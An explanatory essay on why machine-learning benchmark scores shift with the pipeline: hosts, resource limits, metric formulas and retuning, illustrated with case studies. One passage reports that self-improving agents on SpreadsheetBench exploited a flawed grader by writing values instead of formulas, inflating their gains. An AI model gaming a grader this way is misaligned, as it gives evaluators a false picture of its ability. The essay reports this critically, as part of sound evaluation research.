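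Hosts did noticeably worse with the recently released GLM-4.6 than with the more established Qwen3. That is a problem because evaluators want to publish scores for new models as soon as possible. If a host repairs its software a month after the release, the same model will score higher when retested. A leaderboard that keeps the first score will underrate the model relative to rivals tested later.

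The programming interface used to call a model can also change its score. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified when evaluators use its newer interface instead of the older one that most hosts support. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-point difference between its own interface and the common one on tau-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks. Both figures come from developers who want customers to use their preferred interfaces, but an evaluator who uses another interface could make a model look much weaker than it is.

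Running the model on one's own machines avoids faulty hosts but not other differences in how the model is run. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026) points out that the software that loads and runs a model can vary in how it formats the conversation, divides text into tokens, sets the randomness and cleans up the output. Two evaluators can therefore get different scores from the same weights and questions.

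### Memory limits and other features of the machine

Coding agents install software, run tests and start other programs, so the computer they work on affects what they can do. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, recommends how much memory and processing power to provide for each task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company followed these recommendations but got scores that didn't match the official leaderboard.

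Anthropic's system treated each recommended amount as both a guaranteed minimum and a strict maximum, and it shut down any task that exceeded the limit even for a moment. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the computing environment, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability. The official leaderboard's system used the same recommended amounts but tolerated short bursts above them.

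Anthropic ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold and tasks under six resource limits, from a strict cap at the recommended amount to no limit. Environment errors fell from 5.8% under the strict cap to 2.1% at three times the recommended amount, and to 0.5% with no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than under the strict cap, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance.

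Most of the gain came from methods that the agent could use only with more memory, rather than from preventing crashes. Up to three times the recommended memory, crashes became rarer but the score hardly changed, because the agent would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Beyond that point, the crash rate fell by another 1.6 points and the score rose by almost 4. On a task that involved fitting a statistical network, some models first installed a large collection of Python packages and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed little memory. Changing the limit can therefore reverse the order of two models, because a tight limit favours an agent that uses little memory and a generous one favours an agent that uses whatever is available.

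The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic varied the memory for 227 problems, with 10 attempts at each. Five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. On Terminal-Bench, the 6-point difference was between the extreme settings, and moderate settings differed by just under 2 points. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. It also noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because busy servers respond more slowly, but did not measure this.

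Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since adopted the same approach to setting limits. In the notes on Terminal-Bench 4.0, they describe giving tasks ample resources and then choosing limits that don't affect the scores. They also allow agents eight hours per task, which the leading models rarely exceed.

A test can change even when nobody alters the evaluator's code or machines. Terminal-Bench 2.0 pinned its software environments, but its tasks could also depend on material from the internet. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), that material had changed for nine tasks since the maintainers built the benchmark. They repaired these and 19 other tasks in version 2.1, and the score of Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code rose by 12.1% with no change to the model. Readers could tell from the new version number that the benchmark had been revised, but they had no such sign while the nine tasks were changing.

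### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

Evaluation code can also make a model seem to decline. In the summer of 2023, many users suspected that GPT-4 was getting worse, and *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm it. The paper compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on several tasks, including 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. Chen and colleagues submitted each reply to the site exactly as the model wrote it, and the success rate fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version.

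Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that this tested whether a reply would run, and not whether the code in it was correct. The June version usually put formatting marks around its code. A chat window uses such marks to display code neatly, but LeetCode could not run a program that contained them. In a revised version of their paper, Chen and colleagues also gave the results after removing everything except the code:

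| Model version | Reply as written | Code only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

GPT-4's score fell 42 points by one method and rose 18 points by the other, so the two methods' estimates of the change differ by 60 points. The improvement is less certain than it looks, because 18 points is only nine problems. The fall was a problem for anyone whose software ran GPT-4's replies directly, but it was not evidence that the model had become worse at programming.

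Chen and colleagues treated both versions alike, so pipeline drift did not cause their result, but the table shows how it could have produced a similar decline. An evaluator who extracted the code in March but forgot to in June would have seen GPT-3.5 fall from 46% to 2%. One who added the extraction step between March and June would have seen it rise from 22% to 48%, and 24 of those 26 points would have come from the new step.

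In another of their tests, the older version of GPT-4 had the formatting problem. The model had to answer questions by searching Wikipedia through LangChain, a software package for building agents, and its score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. LangChain required replies in a fixed format and returned an error when it could not read them. In one example, the March version found the right answer but got no credit. It is unclear how much of the 37-point rise came from such errors.

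The dispute over mathematics was partly about the choice of test items. The first version of the paper tested whether GPT-4 could identify primes using 500 numbers, all of which were prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 numbers that were not prime. They found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime", and concluded that both were equally bad. Chen and colleagues then repeated their test with 500 primes and 500 other numbers, and accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June.

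The difference in test numbers helps reconcile these results. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30, to prevent shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Only about 5% of the non-primes between 1,000 and 20,000 pass that filter. Chen and colleagues drew their non-primes from the whole range, where most are even or have another small factor. The March version could apparently recognise many of these easier non-primes, while the June version labelled almost every number non-prime, which is right half the time on a balanced test.

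The prompt also affected the size of the gap. It included an instruction to think step by step, and the March version's replies averaged 638 characters. The June version did not follow the instruction and usually gave a one-word answer. When Chen and colleagues removed the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so about three quarters of the 33-point gap appeared only when the prompt included it.

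## What happens when one metric name covers several calculations?

A metric's name often covers several formulas. Two teams can therefore grade the same saved outputs, report the same metric and publish different scores.

### BLEU and its settings

BLEU was the standard metric for machine translation through the 2000s and 2010s. It compares a program's translation with a human one, called the reference. It calculates the proportion of the program's words, and of its sequences of two, three and four words, that also occur in the reference. It then combines the four proportions into a score from 0 to 100, with a deduction if the translation is too short.

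Before counting, the software has to divide both texts into words, a step called tokenisation. Suppose the reference contains "the rich-text file" and the translation contains "the rich-text format". If the software treats "rich-text" as one word, two of the translation's three words match. If it splits "rich-text" into "rich" and "text", three of the four match, so the proportion rises from 67% to 75% for the same translation.

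In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) measured how much text processing affects the score. Post took one online system's translations in 12 language directions from the 2017 round of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, and scored them with three common ways of processing the output and the reference. Within each language direction, the scores differed by 0.5 to 1.8 points, with an average of about 1 point. No fixed correction would remove the difference, because switching from a popular tokeniser to the one in WMT's official script raised the German–English score from 31.2 to 33.0 but lowered the English–Russian score from 33.3 to 32.0.

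Other settings had larger effects. For English–Finnish, the system scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. Some researchers replaced rare words with a placeholder to simplify training. Accidentally doing the same to the reference would raise the English–Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4. Post's own software once accidentally altered the references, which changed scores by half a point. Readers usually could not check which settings a paper had used. Post could not determine them for four of seven influential papers, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

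Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a program that takes untokenised text, does its own tokenisation and downloads the references itself, so that users never handle them. It prints the score with a signature, a string of short codes joined by plus signs.

Each code records a setting. For example, "c.mixed" means that scoring is case-sensitive, "l.en-de" that the translation is from English to German, and "#.1" that there is one reference. Other codes give the method for handling sequence lengths with no matches, the test set, the tokeniser and the version of SacreBLEU. Two scores with identical signatures come from the same calculation on the same test set. The test-set code is useful because two versions of the 2014 English–German set were in circulation, one with 2,737 sentences and the other with 3,004, and many researchers didn't know this.

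### Scores copied between papers

SacreBLEU's signature helps only if researchers use the tool and report the signature, and many did neither. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020. Nearly 99% used BLEU. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40% compared their results with scores copied from earlier papers, often without using SacreBLEU. Some researchers compared SacreBLEU scores with scores from other tools. Others used a well-known script that had displayed a warning since 2017 that its scores depended on the user's tokenisation.

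Marie and colleagues took the output of two strong systems from WMT's 2020 round and processed it in six common ways. The Japanese–English system's BLEU score ranged from 25.5 to 27.8, and the Chinese–English system's from 36.6 to 39.5. Without extra processing, another Japanese–English system scored 26.6 with SacreBLEU, ahead of the first one's 25.5, although WMT's human evaluation had ranked the first one top. A paper that copied the 26.6 and reported 27.8 for the first system would have reversed their BLEU order through text processing alone.

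A copied score usually comes without the translations behind it, so nobody can grade them again or test whether a difference in scores is due to chance. Copying a score doesn't make a paper's conclusion false, and Marie and colleagues did not estimate how many conclusions were false.

### What translation researchers use now

All this is largely history, because BLEU has lost its central place. WMT's 2025 automatic ranking did not use it. The organisers instead combined the ratings of two large language models with three metrics trained to imitate human judgement (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). For two languages where the reliability of these methods was unknown, they used chrF++, an older metric based mainly on matching character sequences. Human ratings then took precedence over the automatic ranking wherever available.

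For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge all the main submissions except obviously broken ones, and to publish no preliminary automatic ranking. Many language pairs would have no human reference translation, which rules out a traditional BLEU score.

Newer metrics have version problems too. COMET, the best-known trained metric, is a neural network that predicts how people would rate a translation. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the same COMET model on the same translations with an old and a current version of its software. The English–German score rose from 0.796 to 0.837, while the English–Chinese score fell from 0.911 to 0.862. Of the 417 papers they checked, 50 reported COMET scores without naming the model. They released sacreCOMET, which prints a signature like SacreBLEU's.

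A signature makes two scores comparable only when the metric treats both sets of translations alike. *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts* (2026) finds that COMET's tokeniser biases scores for Indian languages depending on the script, and that rescaling only partly corrects this.

WMT's 2025 ranking avoids one problem because its scores clearly can't be compared meaningfully between years. In each language pair, the best system always gets 1, the worst gets a score equal to the number of systems, and the rest fall in between, so a system's score depends on which others entered. The organisers had also changed the component metrics and how they combined them since the year before.

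### Nine per cent for finding one car

KITTI is a benchmark for self-driving cars. In its 3D detection task, a program draws boxes around the cars in a scene and gives each box a confidence score. Precision is the share of its boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real cars that it finds. If the evaluator accepts boxes with lower scores, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision summarises this trade-off in one number.

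KITTI originally calculated it from 11 levels of recall: 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. At each level r, the evaluator takes the highest precision that the detector reaches at recall r or above, and then averages the 11 values:

AP = (1/11) × Σ max precision at recall ≥ r

Suppose a detector reports only one box, which is correct, in a test set with 1,000 cars. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 0.001. At recall level r = 0, the highest precision is 100%. The detector never reaches a recall of 0.1, so the values at the other ten levels are zero. The average is 100/11, or 9.09%, even though the detector found only one of the 1,000 cars.

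In *Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection*, Simonelli, Rota Bulò and colleagues (2019) pointed out this flaw and proposed using 40 recall levels instead: 1/40, 2/40 and so on, up to 1. The lowest level is now 2.5% recall, so the single box scores zero. Removing the zero level matters more here than the finer spacing. A detector that finds 10% of the cars and makes no mistakes gets 2/11, or 18.2%, under the old formula and 4/40, or 10%, under the new one. If it finds 90% of them without mistakes, the scores are 90.9% and 90%, so the flaw mainly inflated the scores of weak detectors.

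Detectors that used a single camera image were weak in 2019. Simonelli and colleagues list ten published results for medium-difficulty cars in KITTI's validation data, and nine are below 9.09%. These detectors found more than one car, but they also reported many wrong boxes. If a detector's most confident box is wrong, its precision never reaches 100%, so it doesn't get full credit even at zero recall.

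KITTI's website already published enough of each detector's precision and recall values to calculate the new score without running anything again. These are test results for medium-difficulty cars, in per cent:

| Detector | 11 levels | 40 levels |
|---|---|---|
| MonoDIS, larger training set | 15.12 | 7.94 |
| MonoGRNet | 12.90 | 5.74 |
| ROI-10D | 10.30 | 2.02 |
| MonoDIS | 6.15 | 4.89 |
| OFTNet | 2.50 | 1.32 |
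| FQNet | 2.42 | 1.51 |

ROI-10D loses four fifths of its score and falls behind the smaller-data version of MonoDIS, which it had led by 4 points. MonoDIS is Simonelli and colleagues' own detector, so they benefited from the change, but anyone can check the arithmetic that supports it.

KITTI adopted the 40 levels on 8 October 2019, according to *MonoSIM* (2022), a later paper on the same task. Someone who then compared MonoGRNet's 12.90 under the old formula with the 7.94 that the better version of MonoDIS scored under the new one would have thought detection had become 5 points worse. MonoDIS is ahead by 2.2 points under either formula. *MonoSIM* still used the old formula for some of its experiments, to compare its results with a paper from before the change.

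### Ten libraries, one set of recommendations

Recommender systems suggest films, products or songs, and researchers usually grade them with ready-made software libraries. In *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems*, Tamm, Damdinov and Vasilev (2021) gave ten libraries the same film recommendations and the same record of which films each user later rated highly. They calculated every metric except AUC on each user's top 20 recommendations. Not every library offered every metric.

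| Metric | What it usually measures | Values obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of the 20 films that the user liked | 0.058 |
| Recall | Share of the user's liked films among the 20 | 0.096 |
| HitRate | Share of users who liked at least one of the 20 | 0.475, 1.15 |
| MRR | 1 divided by the position of the first liked film | 0.186, 0.275 |
| MAP | Precision at the position of each liked film, averaged | 0.003, 0.023, 0.032, 0.039, 0.073 |
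| NDCG | Liked films, with more credit near the top of the list | 0.08, 0.09, 0.093, 0.463 |
| AUC | How well liked films rank above the others | 0.283, 0.687, 0.688, 0.705 |

The libraries agreed only on precision and recall. One reported a HitRate of 1.15, which can't be a share of users because it exceeds 1. That library had calculated the average number of liked films per user, and its accompanying paper cited a third definition, which amounted to recall.

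Mean average precision (MAP) had the widest variety of values, and three of the five come from defensible definitions. For each user, the library finds the positions of the liked films, calculates the precision down to each of those positions, adds these up and divides by some number. If a user likes two films in total, and they appear at positions 1 and 4, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, which add up to 1.5. Dividing by the number of films the user likes gives 0.75, and dividing by the length of the list, 20, gives 0.075.

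For a user who likes 50 films and has the same two hits, the first method gives 0.03 and the second still gives 0.075. A third method divides by the smaller of the two divisors, so that a perfect list always scores 1, and gives 0.75 for the first user and 0.075 for the second. Across all users, the three methods gave 0.032, 0.023 and 0.039. The other two values were errors. One library returned 0.073 because it added up the precision at all 20 positions, contrary to its documentation, and another returned 0.003 because of a bug in the divisor.

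A team that moved from the first method to the third would see its MAP rise by about 22% with the same recommendations. Copying a MAP score from another paper is therefore risky, especially since 7 of the 15 papers that Tamm and colleagues checked defined their metrics unclearly or not at all. They tested only one recommender, so their results don't show how often the choice of library changes which of two systems scores higher.

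### Measuring how much faster an agent makes a program

Some newer benchmarks ask coding agents to make real software run faster. Each task comes with a reference patch, a code change known to speed up the software, and the evaluator compares the agent's patch with it. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (July 2026), Chen, Sun and colleagues checked the reference patches and scoring rules of three such benchmarks.

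They first ran all 740 reference patches three times on each of four types of Google cloud computer. The computers had the same number of virtual processors and the same memory, but their chips came from different makers and generations. The table counts the patches that passed in all 12 runs:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Faster than the original code | Met the benchmark's own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
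| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

Requiring 12 passes out of 12 is strict, and a patch that failed once may still be useful. GSO's own rule is also strict, generally requiring a speed-up of at least 1.2 times on every selected test. SWE-Perf has a more basic problem because its typical reference patch changed the running time by only 0.03%, compared with more than 50% for the other two benchmarks. An agent that matches such a patch may have achieved nothing measurable, even though SWE-Perf's timings varied less between runs than the others' did.

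The scoring rules differ too. GSO counts a task as a success if the agent's patch is correct and at least as fast as the reference. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speed-up by the reference's speed-up to get a ratio for each task, raises any ratio below 0.001 to that floor, and takes the harmonic mean of the N ratios:

score = N / Σ (1 / ratio)

A very small ratio makes this sum very large. Suppose an agent matches the reference on 497 tasks and fails on one where the reference is 500 times faster than the original code. SWE-fficiency treats a failed patch as leaving the code unchanged, so the ratio for that task is 1/500. The sum is 497 + 500 = 997, and the score is 498/997, or 0.50. Under GSO's rule, the same agent would score 99.8%.

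Real results are similarly lopsided. Among the eight submissions that Chen and colleagues examined, the ten worst tasks out of 498 made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum. To see how much this affected the ranking, they raised the floor from 0.001 to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2 to the sum. The table also gives the number of tasks on which each submission beat the reference. All the submissions used the same scaffold, so the table lists them by model:

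| Model | Official score (floor 0.001) | Score with floor 0.5 | Tasks faster than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 | 0.904 | 212 |
| GPT-5 | 0.157 | 0.867 | 228 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.155 | 0.952 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 | 0.944 | 259 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.116 | 0.767 | 164 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.106 | 0.818 | 185 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.102 | 0.888 | 235 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.031 | 0.613 | 38 |

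Raising the floor changed six of the eight ranks and reversed the order within 8 of the 28 pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 ranks first by the official score, third with the higher floor and fifth by the number of tasks on which it beat the reference.

The official rankings of GSO and SWE-fficiency order 9 of their 28 shared model pairs differently, and GPT-5 is seventh on one and second on the other. When Chen and colleagues applied GSO's scoring rule to the SWE-fficiency results, 6 disagreements remained, so the scoring rule explains some of the disagreement and the different tasks probably explain much of the rest. Applying SWE-fficiency's rule to both sets of results increased the disagreements to 11.

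Chen and colleagues accept that a benchmark may reasonably penalize severe slowdowns, and they don't recommend 0.5 as the right floor. But a failed patch that nobody installs doesn't change the program's speed, and under the official rule one such failure can cancel out hundreds of successes.

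## How much reported progress survives a rerun in one common pipeline?

Changes to test items, evaluation code or metric formulas can each move a score as much as a typical new model does. Researchers have rerun competing methods under common conditions to find out how much published progress is real. Most of the gains they checked shrank and many disappeared, but some large ones held up. Pipeline drift only partly explains the lost gains. Reruns also average out lucky results, and they often give older methods the tuning they missed the first time.

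### Small reasoning models on mathematics problems

After DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, many groups tried to improve the small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate it. Most used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers. Some groups tested their models on one answer per question, while others averaged over 64, and temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7.

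Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested the finished models again on six mathematics benchmarks. They used one harness and one type of graphics card, and chose the temperature and prompt format that suited each model. They averaged ten runs on the smallest benchmarks and three on the rest. The table gives the starting model's scores on five of the benchmarks and the gains of five models built on it, in percentage points:

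| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 71.5 | 84.9 | 52.4 |
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 | −1.0 | +3.5 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 | +0.4 | +1.5 | −0.8 | +1.3 |
| Open-RS3 | +1.0 | +2.4 | −2.3 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 | +4.7 | +7.3 | +3.0 | +4.1 |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 | +8.0 | +4.7 | +2.9 | +3.1 |

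The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10–15% on AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench. In the rerun, none of the three models was significantly better than the starting model. The rerun used the same trained models, so the discrepancy must come from how they were evaluated or from chance.

Luck could account for much of the reported gain. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and single-run scores on the smaller benchmarks had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. Moving an Open-RS model to another computer cluster changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. Changing the harness left one model's score unchanged and lowered another's by 4.5 points, a difference of only four answers across three runs of 30 problems. The rerun shows that the gain was unreliable, but not how much of it came from the pipeline.

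Hochlehnert and colleagues describe DeepScaleR as the only one of these reinforcement-learning models with robust gains. That seems a little unfair to FastCuRL, which gained more than DeepScaleR on three of the five benchmarks in the table. They rate it lower because its gain on AIME 2025 was not significant, but in a separate comparison in the same paper, DeepScaleR's lead on that test is 4.4 points instead of 8.0. Their headline chart also makes the gains look weaker than they are, because it compares ten-run averages with the spread of R1-Distill's single runs, and an average of ten runs varies much less than a single run. DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points on AIME 2024 is about three times its uncertainty from run-to-run variation.

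By contrast, several models trained on worked solutions from a stronger model kept their gains in the rerun. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 12.3% on AIME 2024 and 7.3% on AIME 2025, while OpenThinker, a Qwen model trained this way, scored 30.5% and 26.0%. These gains are too large for any plausible choice of seed or harness to remove.

A reported gain can also be too large because the starting model's score is too low. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in recent reinforcement-learning papers with official or standardised scores for the same models. If a paper understates the starting score, some of the reported gain was available without training, just by running the model properly. They suspect that the training sometimes teaches a model little more than the format of the test. A reader commenting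 on the post concluded more cautiously that the papers offer too little evidence for their claims, which may still be true.

### Forecasting models after equal tuning

Papers on time-series forecasting have made bolder claims. The TimeMixer paper reported that its model had the lowest squared error in up to 93.8% of comparisons. For *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) retrained TimeMixer and four other leading models on 14 datasets. They tried up to 40 combinations of settings, including input length, model size and learning rate, for each model on each dataset, then trained the best combination three times with different random seeds.

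In the table, a rank of 1 is best and 5 is worst, so five equally good models would each average 3:

| Model | Year | Comparisons won in its own paper | Average rank in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 2022 | 50.0% | 3.21 |
| PatchTST | 2023 | 87.5% | 2.93 |
| TimeMixer | 2024 | 93.8%, or 81.2% with tuned rivals | 3.00 |
| iTransformer | 2024 | 33.3%, or 71.4% after averaging similar datasets | 2.93 |
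| TimeXer | 2024 | 85.7% | 2.93 |

The rerun showed almost none of the clear improvement from each model to the next that the win rates suggest. Those rates were never comparable, since each paper chose its own baselines and datasets. DLinear, which is little more than a linear formula, was barely behind transformers published two years later. On the three groups of datasets that Brigato and colleagues checked, the tuned models did at least as well as in their original papers, so there is little sign that the rerun put them at a disadvantage.

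Which model looked best depended on which datasets and forecast horizons were included in the average. Averaged over all 14 datasets, iTransformer had an error of 0.57, against 0.71 for TimeXer. Without MotorImagery, a dataset of brain signals, their errors were 0.48 and 0.49. TimeMixer's average error was 2,408 because its training failed on the Exchange dataset. In a smaller comparison with four forecast horizons, leaving out one horizon at a time produced three different winners.

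Brigato and colleagues also built their own model, iPatch, which had the best average rank of the six. They used a Friedman test to check whether the models' ranks differed more than chance would explain, and got a p-value of 0.95. This means that six equally good models would produce differences at least that large about 95% of the time. With only 14 datasets, four of them closely related, the test could still miss a modest difference.

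The paper does claim one reliable improvement, because iPatch beat iTransformer on 11 of the 14 datasets. This is weak evidence, since two equally good models would split the datasets at least that unevenly about 6% of the time, and among the 15 possible pairs of six models, chance would produce about one such result. The choice of model can still matter even without an overall champion. On MotorImagery, iTransformer's error was less than half that of any other model. *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), the expanded version of the paper, covers eight models and about 5,000 trained networks and also concludes that there is no champion.

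Drift doesn't explain all of this lost progress. Evaluation code did differ between earlier papers, and some of it had the bug that dropped the last test windows. But Brigato and colleagues also retrained the models, and tuning alone can have a large effect. On one weather forecasting task, tuning cut DLinear's error by 15%, from 0.198 to 0.168, which is enough to put it ahead of a model that had beaten the untuned version by 10%.

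Tuning changes the model, so in the decomposition at the start, a badly tuned rival counts as a worse m₀ rather than a different pipeline. A common pipeline doesn't automatically correct bad tuning. For fairness, one widely used benchmark gave every model 96 past readings as input, even though DLinear's creators had warned that their model needs at least 336. The identical settings therefore favoured models that cope with short inputs.

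The same confusion appeared in traffic forecasting. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Progress in Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, collected published scores for Graph WaveNet, a common baseline. On the PEMS04 traffic dataset, its average error was 28.15 in one paper, about 25 in several others and 19.36 in another, although all of them used the last 12 readings to predict the next 12. When Shao and colleagues reran it in their common pipeline, BasicTS+, the error was 18.80. A new model with an error of 20 would therefore look 29% better than Graph WaveNet's worst published score, but 6% worse than its score in the rerun. Shao and colleagues attribute the inconsistent scores to differences in data processing, training and evaluation code. Since they standardised all three at once, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

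Researchers have been rediscovering this for years. *Running Fast, Standing Still*, a survey of such cases, cites a 2018 study in which the original generative adversarial network, a type of image generator, matched its successors when given more computation for tuning. It also cites the LSTM, a 1997 design that outscored newer ones at language modelling after researchers adjusted its settings. More recently, *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* argues that supposedly minor implementation choices can matter more than the new layers proposed in forecasting papers. One such choice is whether a model shares all its parameters across the time series or has some specific to each.

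### Self-improving agents after repairs to the graders

Work on agents that improve without retraining most clearly separates the effect of grading from everything else. In this approach, a program repeatedly rewrites an agent's prompt, written notes or scaffold, and keeps the versions that score higher. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) audited the largest reported gains on 12 benchmarks. They compared each agent before and after improvement, using both the evaluation released with the method and a repaired one.

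They found a flaw in the released evaluation of eight benchmarks. The table shows scores before and after improvement on four of them:

| Benchmark | Model | Released evaluation | Repaired evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.3 → 73.7 | 69.4 → 75.3 |
| AIME 2025 | GPT-5.4 nano | 32.0 → 87.3 | 85.8 → 87.7 |
| DocVQA | GPT-5.4 nano | 61.0 → 82.0 | 88.3 → 88.1 |
| HotpotQA | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.4 → 71.0 | 78.3 → 85.9 |

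On SpreadsheetBench, the agent fills in cells of a spreadsheet. The released grader read formula cells without calculating them, so it counted every formula as an empty cell. The improved agents had learned to write the resulting numbers instead of formulas. When Zeng and colleagues added one sentence to the original prompt telling GPT-5.6 Luna to do this, its score rose by 39.9 points, slightly more than the 38.4 from the full improvement process. Recalculating the formulas raised the original agent's score by 34 points and the improved agent's by less than 2. This is the same kind of interaction between model and pipeline as in the opening example, but much larger.

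Across the 22 combinations of model and benchmark with a repaired result, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Those combinations exclude the four benchmarks where Zeng and colleagues found no flaw. Gains on those four ranged from 2.7 to 18.3 points, with a median between 10 and 11, and the audit gives no reason to discount them. Part of the gain on HotpotQA, which tests questions that require several Wikipedia articles, also survived, because the agents had become better at finding the right articles. The roughly 95% drop in the median therefore does not show that 95% of progress in this field was spurious.

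Reported gains also depend on how weak the starting point was. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, two methods that rewrite the scaffold improved two of the models by 16 to 32 points. The original agent could remember only its last two steps, and one run that changed only this setting gained 29 points. No grading flaw was involved, so the improvement is real for anyone using that agent, but a programmer could have made the same change by hand in a minute.

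The same faulty grader scored both agents, so the SpreadsheetBench gain was not drift. But fixing the grader without announcement between two entries would have nearly doubled the score of an unchanged GPT-5.6 Luna agent.

### A gap that closes while the pipeline stays the same

A lead can also vanish for a reason that has nothing to do with the evaluation code. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, ran 56 language models through EleutherAI's harness in exactly the same way. They compared models trained before and after November 2023 on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Newer models often do better simply because their developers used more computation, so the comparison had to allow for that. It modelled accuracy A as

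A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where C is the computation used in training, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above guessing, r is the score from guessing, and α is the rate of improvement after that point. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Then they gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Both leads shrank to about half a point. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, presumably because developers had already trained the newer ones on such material. This practice is legitimate and doesn't require leaked test questions. To check the explanation, the researchers gave the extra training to only some of the older models. These models then outscored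 copies without it by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, but the lead disappeared when the copies got the same training.

Drift can't explain a gap between models that were all scored with one unchanged pipeline, but a change of pipeline could have produced the same pattern. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the usual method selects the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no lead under that method. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, newer models led by about as much as they did on MMLU.

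Whether the lead counts as progress depends on what the comparison is for. Someone who needs a model to answer multiple-choice questions today should prefer the newer one, but those 7 points should not count as evidence that developers have found a more efficient way to train models in general.

### Are rankings sturdier than scores?

Moritz Hardt, one of the researchers behind that study, defends benchmarks by arguing that their rankings replicate even though their scores don't. His essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives several examples from image recognition. Models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on the far larger ImageNet. Researchers also trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web pictures built to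 differ from ImageNet, and the designs ranked in the same order. Earlier, in 2019, Recht and colleagues tested models on a fresh ImageNet test set they had collected, and found that accuracy fell while the order of the models largely stayed the same.

This is strong evidence that a decade of progress in image recognition did not come from measurement error. Current language models offer some support as well, since developers' and independent scores on GPQA-Diamond agree.

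The defence depends on the pipeline treating all the models alike. *On Evaluating Methods vs. Evaluating Models* makes the point in general terms: comparisons between methods withstand distortions that don't depend on the model. Suppose a score is the sum of three parts,

S(m, p) = q(m) + b(p) + e(m, p)

where q is the model's quality, b is a bonus that pipeline p gives to every model, and e is whatever it gives to this model in particular, including luck. For two models in the same pipeline, b cancels. The better one comes first as long as its lead in q is larger than any disadvantage in e. When the models went through different pipelines, as they often do on a leaderboard with entries from several years, b doesn't cancel and can reverse the order by itself.

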